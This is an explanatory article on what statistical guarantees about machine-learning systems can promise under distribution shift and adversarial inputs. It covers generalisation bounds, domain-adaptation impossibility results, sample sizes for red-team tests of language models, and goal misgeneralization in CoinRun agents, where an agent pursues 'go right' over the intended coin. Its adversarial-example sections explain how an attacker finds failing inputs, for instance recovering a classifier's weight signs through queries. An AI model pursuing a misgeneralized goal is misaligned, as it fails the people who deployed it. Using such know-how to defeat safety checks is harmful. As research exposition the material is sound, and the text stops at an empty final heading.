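# Distribution shift and adversarial inputs: what it takes to guarantee the behaviour of a machine-learning system

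## What a guarantee about a learned system says

In machine learning, engineers have a program select the rule that turns inputs into outputs, rather than writing it themselves. The program chooses from a large set of candidate rules according to how well each fits a collection of examples. Spam filters, medical image classifiers and language models are all made this way. Before release, developers test the selected rule on examples that were not used to select it, and a low error rate is often their main evidence that the system will behave well. In use, however, the system receives a different mix of inputs from the one in the tests, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. Some users also search for inputs that make it fail, which researchers call *adversarial inputs*.

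CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contrasts this with control theory, which lets engineers build aircraft with a validated and extremely low chance of failure. Modern machine learning has no general equivalent, though mathematicians have proved many bounds on the behaviour of learned systems, each under its own assumptions. Researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others close to it, have argued that formal work on learning and agency could supply the missing bounds. Judging any of these results requires some vocabulary from statistical learning theory.

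### Training, testing and risk

To build a spam filter, developers collect messages, and people label each one as spam or legitimate. A *hypothesis* is a rule for turning a message into a label. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rules that the learning program can select from, for example every setting of the weights in a neural network of a given shape. A *loss function* assigns a number to each prediction, usually 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, though other values can suit an application better. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. A more expensive house would need a different loss function and perhaps a different alarm.

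The labels and the loss together are the filter's *specification*, a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable. A bound is only as good as its specification. If the people who labelled the messages marked all newsletters as spam, a proof that the filter rarely errs shows that it rarely lets a newsletter through.

The *risk* of a hypothesis is its expected loss under a stated distribution of situations. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of an error on the next message. Nobody can observe it directly. Developers can calculate the average loss on the messages they have, but that average is a fair estimate of the risk only if those messages had no influence on which hypothesis they chose. Seldin shows how wrong the estimate can otherwise be. In the example, a program must predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day,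 and the hypothesis class contains every possible mapping from numbers to "even" or "odd". For any sample of students, some mapping fits perfectly. If the sample covers at most half of the students, that mapping can do no better than guess about the rest, so its risk is at least one quarter even though its error on the sample is zero.

Developers therefore use a separate test set. It loses its value as soon as they use it to choose between systems, because the chosen system may have scored best by luck on those particular examples. Seldin considers many popular public datasets "heavily overfitted" because research groups try one method after another on the same data and publish the best results.

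Training and testing both rely on the *i.i.d.* ("independent and identically distributed") *assumption*, that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution. Real data can violate either condition. If a test set of ten thousand messages consists of a hundred near-copies of each of a hundred messages, it provides about as much information as a hundred messages. If developers train a language model on *The Wall Street Journal* and then apply it to Twitter, the distribution changes, although both sources are in English. Using a model can also violate the assumption. In Seldin's example, a program predicts congestion on a network link, and its predictions stop being valid once operators reroute traffic according to them.

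### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee about a learned system has four parts:

- the property promised, such as "the error probability is below 1%" or "the label does not change";
- the set of situations covered, which may be a distribution, a collection of distributions or a region of inputs;
- the assumptions, such as independent sampling or a correct hypothesis in the class;
- the probability that the guarantee itself is wrong, usually written δ (delta), because the data behind it may have been unrepresentative.

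People often confuse δ, the probability that the evidence for a guarantee is misleading, with the probability that the system fails. For example, the claim that a system's failure probability is below one in a thousand may rest on evidence that has a 5% chance of being misleading, in which case δ is 0.05. When a property is proved from the model's weights, δ is zero, apart from errors in the proof or in the software that checks it.

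### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the filter classifies 10,000 fresh messages, drawn independently, and makes no mistake. Let p be its true failure probability on that distribution and n the number of tests. The probability of passing one test is 1 − p, so the probability of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Now find the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

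(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3.0 / n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For n = 10,000, the result is about 3 in 10,000. If the true failure probability p were higher than this, a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so a tester who sees one can state with 95% confidence that p is below that bound.

The property here is a failure probability under 0.03%, and the situations covered are new draws from the distribution that supplied the tests. The assumptions are that the draws are independent and the distribution does not change. δ is 5%, which means that a system with a failure probability above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing the test procedure. To say that this filter is 95% likely to be good, a tester would also need to know how common good filters were before testing.

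Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% only raises the bound to about 7 in 10,000. Bounding a lower failure probability p takes many more tests, because n grows in proportion to 1/p. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the test suites that developers use to look for harmful answers from language models. For a harm that occurs in 1% of trials, 299 prompts keep the chance of false certification below 5%, so AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough. For rare harms, existing benchmarks are too small by a factor of about 1,000. The paper then takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that a laboratory could run. If the feared rate of a harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from that many trials would not even halve the odds that the true rate is the feared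 one rather than half of it.

A bound that sounds strict can also allow many failures at the scale of deployment. A bound of three failures in 10,000 allows 300,000 failures over a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query in a test elicits a bad behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They could then forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range.

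Small samples give weak bounds even when no errors are observed. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false signals among 20 components in its control arm. The 95% upper limit on the false-signal rate is therefore 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. The paper's stated claim does not cover unseen classes of component or controls from a shifted distribution.

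### The price of choosing among many hypotheses

The calculation above applies to one filter, fixed before the test. Learning involves choosing among many candidates, which makes a lucky test result more likely. Suppose 20 filters each have a failure probability of 3 in 10,000, and each is tested on its own 10,000 messages. Any one filter has a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 64%. A developer who picks a filter because it made no errors, and reports that result, has therefore learned very little about how often it will fail.

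Learning theory corrects for this with a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how far the risk can exceed the error that developers observed. For a class of M hypotheses the derivation is short. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, implies that for any single hypothesis the observed error on n examples falls short of the risk by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of M hypotheses is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, M · e^(−2nε²), a step known as the union bound. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result that Seldin proves: with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h in the class satisfies

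R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) )

Here R(h) is the risk and r(h) is the observed error on the n examples. The square root is the margin for chance error. It shrinks as n grows, but halving it takes four times as many examples. It widens as M grows, because more hypotheses mean more chances of a misleading fit, and as δ shrinks, but both affect it only through the logarithm. Because the inequality holds for all M hypotheses at once, it holds for whichever one the learning program selects.

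A tighter bound applies when the selected hypothesis makes no errors on the examples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, derives it from the same expression as the 10,000-test example. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and the union bound multiplies this by M. Solving for ε gives a risk of at most (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is the familiar 3/n.

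For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the two versions give these values:

| Hypotheses in the class | Margin above the observed error | Bound on risk when the observed error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 2.9% | 0.17% |
| All settings of a network with 1 billion 16-bit weights | over 100% | over 100% |

The bound in the last row is true but uninformative, since no error probability exceeds 100%. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Theorists have therefore replaced ln M with finer measures of how rich a class is. A simpler remedy is to test the trained network on fresh data. The network is then one fixed hypothesis, so 10,000 tests without a failure bound its failure probability on the test distribution at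 3 in 10,000, however many weights it has.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a hypothesis with zero risk. Under this assumption, some hypothesis makes no errors on the examples, so the sharper bound applies. Without it, the goal is weaker. In agnostic learning, the learner aims only to come close to the best hypothesis in the class, however good or bad that is. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) includes a theorem that every finite class is learnable in this sense. But if every filter in the class uses only the subject line, even the best one may be poor, and more data will not improve it.

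### Average-case and worst-case promises

All the bounds so far concern an average over one distribution. The promise changes when its quantifier does, that is, when "on average" gives way to "for every". Write P for the training distribution and R_P(h) for the risk of h under P. Three forms of promise recur in the literature:

- On average over the training distribution: R_P(h) ≤ ε.
- On average over every distribution in a set U: R_Q(h) ≤ ε for each distribution Q in U.
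- For every single input in a set S: h behaves acceptably on each x in S.

A hypothetical defect shows how these guarantees differ. Suppose the filter mislabels every message that contains a certain phrase, makes no other mistakes, and the phrase occurs in one message in a million. The risk under P is then one in a million. The filter has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests, and the conclusion that its failure probability is below 3 in 10,000 is correct. If the phrase then becomes popular and occurs in one message in ten, the error rate rises to 10%, although the filter has not changed. For these messages, the *density ratio*, which is how many times more probable a situation is in use than it was in training, is 100,000. If U contains this new distribution, the promise over U was false from the start. Any promise for every input in a set S that includes messages with the phrase was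 also false, because a single exception refutes it.

An average-case guarantee over a set of distributions U can become a worst-case one. If U contains distributions that put all their weight on a single input, a bound on the risk under every distribution in U is also a bound on the loss at each of those inputs. A useful guarantee over a set of distributions therefore needs a narrower set, and anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think that the real distribution lies in that set.

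A worst-case guarantee also needs a more complete specification than an estimate of average performance, for which people only have to judge the outputs in a sample. To prove something about every input in S, someone must define acceptable behaviour for inputs that no person has looked at, and nobody has such a definition for spam. The specification must also account for systems that answer partly at random, since they can give a good reply to an input now and a bad reply to the same input later. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that, with prompts and settings held constant, every model tested had a non-zero failure probability, and the estimates settled only after a moderate number of repetitions. For such a system, "acceptable on input x" has to mean either that every possible reply is acceptable or that a stated share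 of replies is.

### Two ways an average-case promise lapses

Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system meets in use follow a different probability distribution from those in training and testing. The bound R_P(h) ≤ ε still holds for the training and testing distribution P, but P no longer describes what the system meets. Changes in weather or fashion, or a new group of customers, can cause the shift without any hostile party.

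An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen, usually by search, to make a system fail. Spam filtering is Seldin's example of a setting where the future does not resemble the past, because spammers change their messages to get past the filter. In the made-up case above, a spammer who discovers the phrase will put it in every message. The phrase's rarity in ordinary mail then offers no protection, and the filter can fail on every message the spammer sends, even if its failure rate on random messages is at most one in a million. A guarantee against such an adversary needs a *threat model*, a statement of which inputs the adversary may choose and what the adversary knows. Zhao points out that such a threat model does not follow from natural distribution shift, so robustness to natural shift need not bring robustness to adversarial inputs, or the reverse.

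Kaur stresses that a published failure rate depends on the model, the procedure for finding failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Readers can therefore learn little from a failure rate published without those four details.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential statement of the problem in that field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed distributional shift among five practical research problems about accidents. They illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. They worried most about silent failure. Speech recognition systems that some of them had trained on clean recordings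 did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. A safety check that is itself a learned model can fail in the same way.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*, with plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. If the problem is realizable, meaning that the model family contains the truth, one model is the best predictor under both distributions, and the only remaining error comes from limited data. The paper calls this assumption doubtful in practice. Even a family of all computer programs does not guarantee it, because a finite amount of data only lets a learner choose among programs up to a certain length, and the program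 that describes nature may be longer.

Amodei and colleagues also borrowed the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a component comes with a definite statement of what it will do and under which conditions. Most machine-learning systems, they wrote, have an "extremely brittle implicit contract" under which they perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. They called for systems that perform well under weaker conditions that are easier to reason about, with statistical assurances about how often they will still fail.

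## Distribution shift: why training data cannot settle behaviour elsewhere

A guarantee that holds after the distribution changes needs an assumption about how it changes. In an early handwriting competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, the training examples came from Census workers and the official test examples from high-school students. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) recounts that systems with less than 1% error on held-out examples from the training source did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later spread both groups of writers across the training and test sets when he built the MNIST benchmark. That made the i.i.d. assumption roughly true of the benchmark, but it did not limit the error on other groups of writers. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites neural networks that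 had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the original one.

### Three kinds of shift

A situation consists of an input x, such as a message, and its correct label y. Let P be the distribution of situations in training and testing, and Q the distribution of situations in use.

- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). An office gives its spam filter to a hospital, where more messages mention drugs, but people there would label any given message in the same way.
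- In *label shift*, the share of each label changes but the inputs within each label look as before, so Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Spam rises from 20% to 60% of all mail, and the spam itself does not change.
- In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). Staff who once wanted a supplier's newsletter now regard it as spam.

Several of these shifts can occur at once. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound on the risk in use that has one penalty for covariate shift and another for concept shift, which Tian calls posterior drift.

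Label shift is the easiest to correct. Suppose the filter misses 5% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. When 20% of the mail is spam, its risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. When spam rises to 60% of the mail, the risk becomes 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. Developers who know the new share can calculate this in advance. Under covariate shift, they would need the error rate for each kind of message and the new frequency of each kind. Under concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong, and developers cannot find out which by recalculating from those labels.

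### The density-ratio inequality

In these symbols, the density ratio of a situation s is Q(s)/P(s). Let W be the largest density ratio of any situation. The risk in use is a sum over situations, and multiplying and dividing each term by P(s) gives

R_Q(h) = Σ Q(s) · loss(s) = Σ [Q(s)/P(s)] · P(s) · loss(s) ≤ W · Σ P(s) · loss(s) = W · R_P(h)

The risk in use is therefore at most W times the risk in training. The derivation assumes only that losses are never negative and that every situation possible in use was also possible in training. In the label-shift example, spam became three times as common, so W is 3 and the inequality gives a bound of 5.4%, while the true risk is 3.4%. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, where all the errors fall on the situations whose frequency grew most.

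For the filter that passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound on R_P was 0.03%, with δ at 5%. If no situation is more than 20 times as common in use as in testing (W = 20), the risk in use is at most 0.6%, with the same δ. Once W exceeds about 3,300, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. The rare phrase that became popular had a density ratio of 100,000, far above that threshold.

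A situation with probability zero in training has an infinite density ratio, so the inequality gives no bound. Developers can still bound the risk if they know the share q of mail in use that is of this new sort. In the worst case the filter errs on all of it, so the risk in use is at most W · R_P(h) + q, where W now covers only the familiar situations. With W = 20 and 2% new mail, the limit is 2.6%.

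In practice, nobody can determine W from the data. If a kind of message that occurs in use is missing from a training sample of 10,000, it may have been rare in training, or it may have been impossible, which would make W infinite. Developers can correct for a biased sample by giving more weight to training examples that are more common in use than in training, but weighting cannot make up for a kind of message missing from the training data.

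### A bound from unlabelled data

The density ratio counts every difference between P and Q, including those that no filter in the hypothesis class could respond to. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound that counts only the differences these filters could respond to. Their example is a developer who has plenty of labelled mail from current users and wants to filter mail for a new user who has little or no labelled mail.

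Take two filters from the class, and measure how often they disagree with each other on the old mail and how often on the new mail. This needs no labels, since anyone can see whether two filters give the same answer. The largest gap between the two rates, over all pairs of filters, is half of what the paper defines as the *divergence* d(P, Q). Every filter h in the class then satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

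The last term, λ, is the *best joint error*, which is the smallest sum of risk on the old mail and risk on the new mail that any single filter achieves. Estimating d from finite samples adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

To prove the bound, let h* be the filter that achieves λ. On the new mail, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the old mail by at most ½ d(P, Q). On the old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, which happens with probability at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. For example, a filter with 1% risk on old mail, a largest gap of 3% and a best joint error of 2% would have at most 6% risk on new mail.

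Developers can estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. The better it does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes of classifier, so developers have to use approximations. A classifier that does worse than the best one gives too low an estimate.

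No such procedure exists for λ, because it contains R_Q(h*), which depends on the correct labels of the new messages, and the developer does not have them. Two new users could receive identical mail and disagree about which of it is spam. The unlabelled data would be the same for both, but λ could be close to zero for one and large for the other. The developer could pay people to label a sample of the new mail, but could then use that sample as a test set and bound the filter's risk directly, without the theorem. Without labels, the developer has to assume that λ is small, which here means assuming that users generally agree on what is spam.

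### What no algorithm can do without new labels

The bound holds for a filter that ignores the new mail while learning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that learners cannot in general avoid the λ term even if they receive unlabelled examples from use as well as labelled training examples. The paper examines three popular assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. In that case, for any learner and any amount of data, there is a labelling rule under which, with probability at least one half, the learner's output is wrong on at least half of the situations in use.

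A construction adapted from the paper shows why. Messages lie at the points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and each filter marks everything below some threshold as spam. The training messages are all legitimate and lie at odd hundredths, while the messages in use lie at even hundredths. For any two filters, the rate at which they disagree differs by at most about 4% between the two sets, so the divergence is small. Covariate shift also holds, trivially, because no point occurs in both sets.

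The learner receives exactly the same data whether every even point is spam or every even point is legitimate. Each answer it gives at an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. The earlier bound accounts for this danger through λ, which is about 98% if the even points are spam, but the learner cannot find out that λ is so high.

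Reweighting the training data does not solve the problem. In the same paper, Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled data from use. In the first, the threshold that best fits the original training data is wrong on every case in use, and reweighting reduces the error towards zero. In the second, the correct labels are flipped in the region where the system is used, so the original threshold is always right and reweighting raises the error towards 100%.

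The line of points also shows why a small distance between two distributions does not guarantee similar risk. One common measure of distance is how far, on average, the training inputs would have to move to become the inputs met in use. Here it is 0.01. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) argues that under covariate shift the risk rises by at most this distance times the model's sensitivity (how fast its loss can change as the input moves). The derivation leaves out how fast the correct label changes. A filter that marks every message as legitimate has zero sensitivity, so the formula implies that its risk in use is no higher than its training risk of zero. If the even points are spam, its risk in use is 100%. These figures hardly change if the even points are given a tiny probability in training, so that covariate shift no longer holds trivially.

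A correct version has to count both rates of change. Suppose there are two labels and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If moving an input by a distance r changes the loss for a fixed label by at most L · r, and the probability of each label by at most K · r, then

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ρ · (L + K)

where ρ is the distance between the distributions. On the line of points L is 0, but the label flips within 0.01, so K is 100 and the bound correctly comes to 100%. A small ρ therefore helps only when both L and K are modest. Developers can sometimes calculate L from the model's weights. K is a property of the world, and estimating it takes labels from the region where the system will be used.

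### The ambiguity argument

The impossibility proofs rely on two labelling rules that the learner cannot tell apart. The same reasoning applies outside the construction:

1. More than one rule available to the learner fits the training data equally well.
2. Some of these rules give different answers in situations that occur in use.
3. The learner has no information about the correct answers there beyond the training data.
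4. Therefore no amount of fitting to the training data can select the correct rule.

The choice between rules that fit the training data equally well depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, the tendency of its design and training procedure to favour some rules over others. This bias may happen to favour the correct rule, but the quality of the fit is no evidence that it does.

The density ratio limits how much two filters that do well in training can disagree in use. If each has a risk of at most 0.03% in training, they disagree on at most 0.06% of training situations, because one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. If the density ratio is at most 20, they disagree on at most 1.2% of situations in use. If the ratio has no limit, they may disagree on all of them.

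Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. According to Plaut, the trained agent collected it roughly 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

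"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is moved away from the right-hand end. The agent learned from reward alone, so it had no way to distinguish the rule its designers meant from the other. The 95% figure was a fair estimate of success on training levels, but levels with the coin elsewhere had probability zero in training, so the density-ratio inequality gave no bound for them.

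To check which rule the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues also replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". The part of the system that estimates future reward gave high values near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports later experiments on CoinRun agents that found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

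An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the role of inductive bias more clearly. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Both choices are consistent with the training data, which never separated colour from shape. The agent's preference for colour came from its design and training procedure.

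Plaut applies the argument to a hypothetical robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put to use, a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with everything the robot saw in training. Plaut concludes that the robot should ask for help. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the robot has no other information. A robot built on a language model has had access to a lot of text in which people mind when vases are broken. That text narrows the set of plausible rules if it influences how the robot moves its arm as well as what it can say about vases.

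### Whether broader training removes the problem

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents behaved much better when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. The density ratio explains part of this improvement, because levels with a random coin were then at most 50 times as common in use as in training, whereas before the ratio had no limit. The ratio cannot explain a further result from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also coped with coins further left, which had never occurred in training.

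Broader training leaves fewer rules that fit the data equally well, because each new kind of example eliminates the rules that get it wrong. But designers have to know which distinction to put into the data. In the coin experiment they knew, because they had designed the failure themselves. The data must also be varied enough. In another maze task, an agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This failure goes further than the ambiguity argument requires, because the training examples already showed that the corner was an imperfect guide. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so a system may meet situations that were not possible when developers trained it.

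The training data of large models cover much of the public internet, which has removed some kinds of shift. Researchers used to measure the robustness of image classifiers by adding blur and noise that were absent from the training set. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that models trained on web-scale collections have already seen such corruptions, so the old tests no longer measure distribution shift for them. The paper therefore introduces six new artificial corruptions.

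Text also changes over time, and a model trained today can only learn from the past. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models separately on each year of three web collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They tested each model on text from other years and compared its loss with that of a model trained on the test year. The extra loss grew with the gap in years, and it was larger when models were applied to later text than when they were applied to earlier text. Some of the drift came from changes in which sites the crawler visited, notably in 2017, but that drift also affects developers who rely on these collections.

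For finished models, it is harder to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall on later material. Thomas and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on dated questions. The models' accuracy on later material fell in a task about which papers a scientific text cites, but rose on questions about news articles. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, recent scores predicted the next year's performance better than older ones. Using only the latest year's score gave an average prediction error about a third lower than using the average of all past years.

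Evidence about the strongest models is mixed. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The model correctly answered 96.0% of 300 older clues and 95.0% of 300 clues broadcast after the paper's cutoff date. The difference is three clues, well within chance. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge transfers to new clues, though the quiz's format hardly changes from year to year.

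*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, shows larger drops. All nine models tested scored lower on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. The drop was 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24 for Grok 4.7. But the newest puzzles may be harder. Lack of exposure cannot explain the drops for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, because their stated training cutoffs are late enough to cover those puzzles.

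Changes of user may matter more than changes of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took real requests to OpenAI models and divided them by month, by type of user and by region. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group and tested them on another, against rivals fine-tuned on the group that supplied the test requests. GPT-4o judged which of the two answers was better, with these results:

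| Change between training and test | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Later months | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | 88% | 2% |
| Different region | 88% | 1% |

The headline figure of 73%, an average over all settings, is the share of comparisons the models lost. It does not measure how much worse the losing answers were, and a slight but consistent difference could produce it. By the paper's preferred measure of textual similarity, different types of user were closer to one another than different months were, yet the models lost twice as often across user types as across months. A small measured distance was therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. The models tested are also far smaller than the leading ones, which learn from a much wider range of users.

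Robots show the largest failures. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found them fragile when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position changed. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction cut the success rate of a two-armed version of the model π0.5 by 63.6% relative to its normal level. Changes of wording hardly affected another model, ACT, but the paper suggests that ACT may ignore the instruction altogether. If so, its consistency would resemble the CoinRun agent's and would be harmless only as long as the task is clear from the scene alone.

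More data of the same kind has not solved this problem. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) notes that even models trained on millions of demonstrations perform much worse under new viewpoints and lighting. Adapting a trained model to the new conditions recovered much of the lost performance in the paper's tests. Combinations of changes are harder to cover in advance. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot model succeeded under each of several changes alone but failed when they occurred together. If a scene has ten features with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations, and a training set that includes every value of every feature can still omit nearly all the combinations.

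## Adversarial inputs: when someone searches for the failure

The shifts in the previous section were unintended, whereas an adversary chooses inputs to make the system fail. Like the spammer who discovers the filter's rare bad phrase, an adversary can search for and find a failing input that random tests miss, then send only that input, so that its probability in use becomes 1. If the input made up one billionth of ordinary mail, its density ratio is now a billion, and the density-ratio inequality allows any failure rate.

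### Robust risk

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out a threat model for images. Their adversary receives an ordinary image x with correct label y and may add any change δ from a set S, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than a small amount. The *robust risk* is the expected worst loss over the allowed changes:

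R_rob(h) = E [ max over δ in S of loss(h(x + δ), y) ]

The expectation is over images from the ordinary distribution P. With the 0-or-1 loss, robust risk is the share of images for which at least one allowed change causes an error. It is never lower than the ordinary risk, because leaving the image unchanged is allowed, and it can be much higher. A classifier that misclassifies 2% of ordinary images has a robust risk of 100% if every image has an allowed change that causes an error.

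The formula compares the model's answer on the changed image with the original image's label, so S must contain only changes that don't change the correct answer. That is a reasonable assumption for pixel changes too small to see. In text, one added "not" can reverse the correct answer, so a suitable S is much harder to define.

The formula does not include the adversary's knowledge, because the maximum covers every allowed change, including those nobody would find. Knowledge affects how quickly an attack succeeds. Some adversaries have the model's weights, some can only run the model on inputs they choose, and some must prepare an attack on one model and hope it works on another.

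An attack that succeeds on 30% of images shows that the robust risk is at least 30%. A better attack may still succeed on the other 70%. Putting an upper limit on the risk requires a proof that covers every allowed change, which certified defences aim to provide.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, three colour values per pixel. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The adversary may change each input by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

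To lower the score as far as possible, the adversary lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. All 3,072 effects then point the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

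The worst change is about 55 times as large as a typical random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. For an image with a score of 0.5, a random change would have to be 29 times its typical size to turn this "cat" into a "dog". Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of that below 1 in 10^179, so random testing would effectively never find such a change. An adversary who has the weights can find one immediately from their signs. An adversary who sees only the score can recover the signs by altering one input at a time, which takes 3,073 queries.

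Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction that most reduced its accuracy, the error rose to 99%, though people can still read such digits. Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over short distances, so the researchers computed which way to change each pixel to increase a network's loss and took one step that way. A type of network called maxout then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, as two networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered digits.

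*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the role of dimension in this account, arguing that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, however many inputs there are. The linear example supports this. The smallest change per input that flips an image is its score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes, here 0.5 / 30.72, or about 4/255. Duplicating every pixel along with its weight doubles both the score and the sum, so the image is exactly as easy to flip as before. The large number of inputs explains why search beats chance by so much, but how small a successful change can be depends on where the boundary lies. Many boundaries can separate the training images equally well.

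### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

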